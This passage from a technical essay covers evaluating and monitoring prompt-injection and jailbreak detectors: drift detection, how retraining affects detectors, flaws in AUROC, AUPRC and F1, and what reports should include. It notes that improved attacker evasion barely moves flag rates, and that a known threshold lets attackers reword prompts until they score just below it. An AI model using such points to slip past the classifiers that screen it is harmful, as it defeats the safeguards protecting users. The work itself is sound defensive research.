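Benign drift and a wave of attacks both raise the flag rate by almost half. A reviewer can tell them apart by reading 100 random flags, which would include about four or five real attacks after benign drift and 36 during a wave of attacks. After benign drift, the team should reset the quantile on fresh traffic and redo the cost calculation. After a rise in attacks, a looser threshold is often better. At a cost ratio of 300, B has the lowest cost on a normal day, but with 800 attacks the daily cost is about 73,000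 at B and 34,000 at the looser C. Tightening the threshold to A to bring the flag rate back down would raise the daily cost to 144,000.

The changes in the last two rows are harder to see in the flags. When evasion improves, flags fall by 35 a day, about the size of ordinary random variation. In the final row, nothing about the flags changes, although more than four times as many attacks get through. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, make the same point about a classifier's block rate, since harm the classifier misses is counted as passed traffic. Only evidence from unflagged items can reveal these missed attacks, such as the audits weighted towards higher scores described earlier, reports from victims, and investigations of known incidents.

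They propose training probes on the classifier's internal state to estimate how often its verdicts are wrong, separately for items it passed and items it blocked, so that missed harm and over-blocking produce separate signals. They gradually added ten unfamiliar kinds of harmful content to traffic screened by Meta's Llama Guard 3, and their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. But the median share of harmful content at the first alarm was 11.5%, more than a thousand times the invented service's attack rate of 100 in a million. The monitor could catch a flood of attacks or a large shift in use, but would probably miss a change as small as a doubling of that rate.

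### Score distributions and user groups

A team can also compare the distribution of recent scores with the distribution at launch. Leong (2026) did this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With a window of 100 scores, the monitor correctly detected 86.8% of artificial shifts, after about 40 items on average. Leong notes that the shifted text was mostly harmful prompts and the background was benign, so an alarm could reflect a change in the mix of prompts as easily as a change in their wording. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless the monitor was recalibrated.

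When attacks are rare, even a large change in their rate barely moves the overall score distribution. A rise from 100 to 1,000 attacks per million requests moves the cumulative distribution by at most 0.0009, and distinguishing that from chance would take more than two million scores. The overall distribution is therefore much less useful for detecting a rise in attacks, but if it has visibly moved, either benign traffic or the detector has almost certainly changed. A bulge confined to the highest scores could be attacks or hard negatives, and someone has to read those requests to find out which.

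A sudden spike in scores at one value may be a malfunction. Leong found that three reasoning models used as monitors returned no valid scores in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens, because their hidden reasoning used up the tokens. Software that replaces an empty answer with a default score would hide this failure.

Distributions and flag rates should be split by user group, language and type of task, since a low average can coexist with a 26% FPR on advanced chemistry questions. Appeals help find groups that nobody thought to separate. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger a switch to a less capable model, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. An immunologist soon reported that standard cancer terminology triggered the switch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever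 seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" did too, though it worked normally by the time the article appeared. In August Anthropic released a rewritten biology classifier that blocks 85% fewer harmless queries than the original, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*.

These complaints don't refute the 5% figure, because a team can't calculate a false-positive rate from appeals. Many people never complain, and some may not notice a switch of model. Nobody appeals against a missed attack either, so a team guided by complaints alone will keep loosening its filter.

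### New attacks and new models

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a dataset of chatbot prompts from 2023. Without updates, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, reduced the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. They attribute this to general-purpose jailbreaks changing slowly in that period, and warn that self-training fails on completely new attacks. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. Each retrained version gives new scores, so its threshold needs to be set again.

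A change to the protected model can matter as much as a change to the detector. The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' production system reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another model's activations will differ. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) applied controlled shifts to such internal representations and found that classifiers built on them could fail while their confidence stayed high. It argues for retraining the classifiers with every model update. Controlled shifts may be harsher or milder than a real update, but checking the effect of a real one takes little work. Before the new model goes live, the operator can run the stored attacks and a fresh benign sample through the whole system, compare the recall for each attack family with the old figures, and repeat the shadow run.

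Sometimes the check will show that the detector no longer ranks attacks above benign items, as happened when Abbasi and colleagues moved their detectors to agents with unfamiliar tools. Setting a new quantile would then restore the FPR, but the filter would block people more or less at random.

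## What to report: whole curves or single figures

A customer thinking of buying a detector, or a researcher comparing it with another, usually gets one or two summary figures for how good it is. Each figure depends on assumptions about the attack rate and the costs, which are mostly left unstated, and two figures can rank the same pair of detectors differently.

### Two detectors whose curves cross

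The section on the ROC curve compared the invented detector with a rival that catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1% and 85% at 1%. Suppose the rival also catches 60% at 0.01% and 90% at 5%. It catches more attacks than the invented detector at FPRs below 0.7% and fewer at higher FPRs. The table gives the usual figures for both. The accuracy and F1 values are the highest each detector reaches at any threshold. In the table, "real traffic" means one attack in 10,000 requests.

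| Figure | Invented detector | Rival | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, half attacks | 0.96 | 0.93 | Invented |
| Accuracy, real traffic | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | Tie |
| F1, half attacks | 0.96 | 0.92 | Invented |
| F1, real traffic | 0.33 | 0.46 | Rival |
| AUROC | 0.981 | 0.946 | Invented |
| Average precision, half attacks | 0.98 | 0.95 | Invented |
| Average precision, real traffic | 0.14 | 0.24 | Rival |
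| Partial area up to 5% FPR, divided by 5% | 0.90 | 0.86 | Invented |
| Partial area up to 1% FPR, divided by 1% | 0.77 | 0.81 | Rival |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 0.90 | 0.85 | Invented |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 0.70 | 0.80 | Rival |
| Lowest daily cost, cost ratio 1,000 | 19,999 | 21,000 | Invented |
| Lowest daily cost, cost ratio 100 | 4,000 | 3,000 | Rival |

Accuracy gives the same weight to a missed attack and a false block. On real traffic, both detectors are most accurate when they flag nothing, so accuracy can't show which one is better.

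F1 is stranger because the cost ratio it implies depends on the detector's own score. F1 equals twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the number of attacks plus the number of flags. Flagging one more item, with probability p of being an attack, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. For the invented detector on real traffic, that cut-off is 17%, which would be right for a cost ratio of 5. For the rival, it is 23%, which would be right for a ratio of 3.3. Both ratios are far below any that the service would defend.

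AUROC gives nearly all its weight to FPRs too high for the service to use, and average precision, the usual version of AUPRC, applies to only one base rate. Partial area and recall at a fixed FPR both depend on the chosen limit. At a limit of 1%, they rank the two detectors differently here, because partial area includes the range below 0.7%, where the rival is ahead.

Expected cost is the only figure in the table that depends on what errors cost the service. It is lower for the rival at cost ratios below about 900 and lower for the invented detector above that. A team that estimated its ratio at between 100 and 8,000, as in the payments example, would have to narrow that range before choosing a detector.

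### Near-ties in PIDS-Bench

Detectors with nearly equal AUPRCs can differ widely in how many false blocks they cause. Shire and Kim trained two language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, which have AUPRCs of 0.9985 and 0.9979 on PIDS-Bench, where 53% of the items are attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa flags 1.2% of ordinary benign inputs and DistilBERT flags 2.5%. On the invented service, DeBERTa would cause about 12,400 false blocks a day and DistilBERT about 24,500.

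The difference is easier to see in precision at lower attack rates. With 99 benign inputs to each attack, DeBERTa's precision is 0.431 and DistilBERT's is 0.284. With 999 to each attack, they fall to 0.070 and 0.038.

The order reverses on partial area below an FPR of 10%, where DeBERTa scores 0.850 and DistilBERT 0.937. Shire and Kim conclude that DistilBERT ranks items more cleanly in this range, but their other figures seem inconsistent with that. At an FPR of 1%, DeBERTa detects 98.4% of attacks and DistilBERT 96.3%. Recall can't fall as the FPR rises, so DeBERTa's recall is at least 0.984 over nine tenths of the range, and its average over the whole range must be at least 0.886. If partial area is scaled to equal average recall, a value of 0.850 is impossible on the same data. Shire and Kim don't say which data or scaling they used, so the reversal may be real on another test set, or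 it may be a mistake. A table of points from each curve would have resolved the question.

None of these figures includes hard negatives, the benign prompts on which the detectors do worst. DeBERTa flags 31% of 872 benign prompts about security and related topics that Shire and Kim took from public collections, and 48% of 600 that they wrote to resemble attacks. They tried every threshold on five training runs of each model, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more on the main test while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. Moving the threshold can't help much, because DeBERTa scores about a third of the hard negatives above 0.9.

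Even a separate FPR for hard negatives can hide differences between groups of prompts. When Shire and Kim added 419 hard negatives to the training data, DeBERTa's FPR on all 1,472 hard negatives fell from 38% to 18%. Almost all of the improvement was on the prompts they had written themselves, where the FPR fell from 48% to 0.1%. On the public prompts, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Someone who saw only the combined figure would expect real users with security questions to notice a difference, but those users probably wouldn't.

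Averages over subject areas have the same weakness. DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.889 on a test covering medicine, law, finance and code. It caught only 44% of the attacks phrased in programming terms, and it flagged 25% of the benign legal texts, though that rate varied a lot between training runs. The overall F1 doesn't show the detection rate a software company would need or the false positive rate a law firm would need.

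### When the leader depends on the limit

Recall at a low FPR suits a service that can tolerate only a few false blocks. AUROC can be a poor substitute for it. Tehabsim and colleagues' jailbreak detector had an AUROC of 0.918 but a recall of 0.002. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found less extreme cases when they tested a range of detectors on four test sets. On a set of 339 attacks and 339 hard negatives, a simple model that counts words and word pairs scored highest on F1 and on both area measures, but DeBERTa, which they trained separately from Shire and Kim's version, caught more attacks at the two lowest FPRs.

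| Hard-negative test set | Word counts | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1, averaged over both classes | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| AUPRC | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Recall at 10% FPR | 0.75 | 0.64 |

These are averages over three versions of the training data, and DeBERTa's results varied widely among them. Its recall at 1% had a standard deviation of 0.19, larger than its lead of 0.12. The curves may well cross, but the order could be different with another three versions.

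The test set is also small for this purpose. With 339 benign items, an FPR of 1% means three false positives, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.6%. Their main test set has only 40 benign items, so "recall at 1% FPR" there is recall with no false positives. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the true FPR is then 7.5%.

Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration explains why some detectors with respectable areas catch almost nothing at low FPRs, though they acknowledge that they didn't test this. It can't explain the figures in the table, because they read recall at each FPR off the ROC curve, and recalibrating the scores without reordering them doesn't change that curve. A detector with low recall at an FPR of 1% ranks too many benign items above the attacks. Poor calibration could still explain bad results at a threshold carried over from other data.

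They also ran a public detector from ProtectAI, for which Shire and Kim had measured an AUROC of 0.974 on their own test. On a conventional injection benchmark, it had higher AUROC and AUPRC than the other detectors in their comparison and caught 33% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. On the hard-negative set, it caught 0.3% at the same FPR, or one attack in 339. Because results for the same model vary this much between test sets, a figure is of little use without its test set.

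### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers hold that AUPRC is better than AUROC when positives are rare. They often cite Saito and Rehmsmeier, who compare two sets of 20 items, one with ten positives and the other with five. In both, the classifier catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags 40% of negatives, so the ROC point and the accuracy are the same. Precision is 0.60 in the first set and 0.33 in the second. Saito and Rehmsmeier object to the ROC plot because a low FPR looks reassuring to readers even when it produces more false positives than true ones. The 1% FPR at point C is an example.

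McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, deny that this makes AUPRC the better figure for comparing models. They start by writing both areas in the same form. If t is the score of a randomly chosen attack, then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

where the flag rate is the share of all items that score above t. Dividing by the flag rate gives much more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where few items score higher.

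They then consider swapping an attack with a benign item that scores just above it, with nothing in between. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more if the pair is near the top. On the invented service, average precision gains about 2,300 times as much from a swap just above threshold A as from one just above C.

The choice between AUPRC and AUROC depends on which mistakes matter, and rarity alone can't determine that. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are serious and people will check only the highest-ranked cases, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules to test. They recommend AUROC when missed positives are serious, as in cancer screening, or when nobody knows how people will use the model.

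Choosing a detector by AUPRC can also favor groups in which attacks are more common. Suppose attacks are 100 times as common among requests in one language as in another. Most of the highest-scoring requests will probably be in the first language, so a team that keeps the version of its detector with the best AUPRC will tend to keep improvements for that language and neglect the other. McDermott and colleagues prove a version of this for two groups. If the model is perfectly calibrated for the group with fewer positives, then as positives in that group become rarer, the single correction that raises AUPRC most becomes almost certain to be in the other group.

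In a simulation, they gave two groups positive rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Picking by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while picking by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar positive rates, but AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group more as the gap widened. The proof's assumption of perfect calibration is strong and the effects on real data were mild, so this is a reason to check each group separately, whether a team uses AUROC or AUPRC.

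Their search of 1.5 million papers found 424 that call AUPRC better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cite nothing for the claim, and 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The claim is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats it and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can be "deceptive" under severe imbalance. By contrast, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) sees no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, and says that people who do so confuse class balance with the cost of errors.

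Separating the plots from the areas under them resolves much of the disagreement. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a precision-recall plot at the real base rate clearly shows the burden of false alarms. McDermott and colleagues accept that a curve is useful for communicating with people who deploy a model, and they are right that the rarity of attacks does not make the area under it a better summary.

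Their advice to fall back on AUROC is less convincing for attack detectors. Even without a particular service in mind, a researcher knows that hardly anyone will block 20% of benign traffic, yet AUROC gives 80% of its weight to FPRs above 20%. The detector in the earlier example that catches nothing until its FPR reaches 1% has an AUROC of 0.973, well above its rival's 0.946. Costly misses justify a looser threshold, but only within the range a service could tolerate. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for a similar reason and maximises recall under a cap on the share of flags that are false. On the invented service, a cap of 95% would allow point B but not C.

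### Hand's objection to AUROC

Hand argued in 2009 that AUROC is incoherent as a measure of cost. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) restates the argument. Let c be the cost of a false block as a share of the two costs combined, C_block / (C_block + C_miss). For each c, there is a threshold with the lowest expected cost. Someone who doesn't know c can give each possible value a weight and average the lowest costs. AUROC is equivalent to an average of this kind, but the weights depend on the detector's own score distributions. Comparing two detectors by AUROC therefore means assuming a different spread of costs for each, although the service's costs are the same whichever detector it buys.

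Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights, fixed in advance, for every detector. He wanted researchers to report it twice, once with weights that reflect their own view of the costs and once with a standard set. Hand and Anagnostopoulos revised the standard set for rare classes, using a beta distribution with parameters π + 1 and 2 − π, which peaks at c = π. On the invented service, the peak is at a cost ratio of 9,999.

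The peak is misleading, though, because the distribution is very wide. When π is tiny, the weight decreases almost linearly from c = 0 to c = 1. About half of it lies on cost ratios below 2.5, where the invented detector is not worth using, and only 2% lies on ratios above 100. The standard H measure is therefore a poor guide for this service. The version with a team's own weights is much better, and amounts to averaging the lowest expected cost over the cost ratios that the team considers plausible.

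According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), defenders of AUROC call Hand's cost distribution unnatural and show that AUROC is consistent under slightly different assumptions, which don't require guessing a distribution of costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos themselves limit the objection to cases where the decision on an item depends only on its own score and a threshold. They also mention that AUROC is the average recall when every FPR is equally likely, a description that is the same for all detectors.

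The replies seem to show that AUROC is a coherent measure of ranking. They don't make it useful for choosing a filter, since no service picks its FPR at random between 0 and 100%. Hand's underlying point, that a comparison should hold the costs fixed, applies equally to F1, which used different cost ratios for the invented detector and its rival.

### The case for whole curves, and three objections

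A reader with a curve can redo the calculation with different costs and a different attack rate. For example, if one request in 1,000 is an attack and a missed attack costs as much as 20 false blocks, the best choice between the invented detector and its rival is the rival at an FPR of 0.1%. If a missed attack costs as much as 1,000 false blocks, the best choice is the invented detector at point D. A reader can work this out from four pairs of rates for each detector, but not from AUROC or AUPRC.

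A leaderboard needs a single number to sort by, and that number can be an expected cost at a stated attack rate and cost ratio, as in the NIST evaluations of speaker recognition. On the invented service, with expected cost given as a share of the cost of having no detector, the invented detector would rank ahead of its rival at a cost ratio of 1,000 (0.20 against 0.21) and behind it at a ratio of 100 (0.40 against 0.30). A leaderboard that let visitors switch between the two ratios would be less misleading than one that ranked by AUPRC, and it could also provide the curves for anyone who wanted a third setting. It should also mark ties, because differences as small as the 0.0006 between Shire and Kim's two detectors are no basis for a ranking.

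Another objection is that readers may see detail in a curve from a small test set at low FPRs, where there are almost no data. This is a fair criticism of a curve drawn without intervals, but a single figure such as recall at 1% FPR comes from the same few benign items and doesn't show how few there are. Drawing the intervals and stopping the curve at the limit from the rule of three would address the problem. For Akinrele and Gowda's main test set, the curve would stop at 7.5% FPR, and readers would see that the data can't support a claim about 1%.

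A company can publish a ROC curve without revealing its thresholds, because the curve shows only the FPR and TPR at each point. Readers can still do every cost calculation. This addresses the strongest objection, which is that publishing thresholds could help attackers. Someone who can see an item's score and knows the threshold can keep rewording an attack until it scores just below. A published threshold also may not suit another training run of the same detector. Shire and Kim's method chose thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904 for five training runs of DeBERTa, with almost the same error rates each time.

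Recall for each attack family is more sensitive, because attackers can use it to choose what to try. Determined attackers can learn much of this by testing the filter, and they can measure it themselves if anyone can download the detector. But for a private system, a published list of weak spots would save them work. A company could reasonably give the full breakdown to auditors and customers under confidentiality, and publish the lowest recall without naming the family. Hiding the whole curve would protect very little and leave customers unable to tell whether the filter suits them.

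### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a report should contain, with entries for the invented detector at point C. The entries assume a test on 1,000 attacks and 10,000 benign requests.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and class counts | One request; 1,000 attacks, 10,000 benign |
| Benign mix | 0.5% hard negatives, as in live traffic; FPR 40% on those, 0.8% on the rest |
| ROC curve on a logarithmic FPR axis, with 95% intervals | Drawn from 0.03% upwards; at C, TPR 88% to 92%, FPR 0.8% to 1.2% |
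| Precision at stated base rates | 0.48 at 1% attacks, 0.083 at 0.1%, 0.009 at 0.01% |
| Recall for each attack family | 96% of 750 known jailbreaks, 72% of 250 translated requests |
| Chosen operating point | C, from separate threshold-setting data |
| Assumed attack rate and costs | 1 in 10,000; cost ratio 1,000 (C is cheapest from 450 to 5,700) |
| Data for recalculation | Every item's score and label, or a table of FPR and TPR at each threshold |

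The counts should refer to independent items, not rewordings of the same jailbreak. If the detector is trained, the report should also give the spread over several training runs, because intervals from one test set don't include it. Each item's score and label are more useful than a table of points on the curve, since readers can use them to recalculate the intervals and regroup the items. If a company can't release them for privacy or security reasons, about twenty points spaced evenly on the logarithmic axis are enough for nearly every cost calculation.
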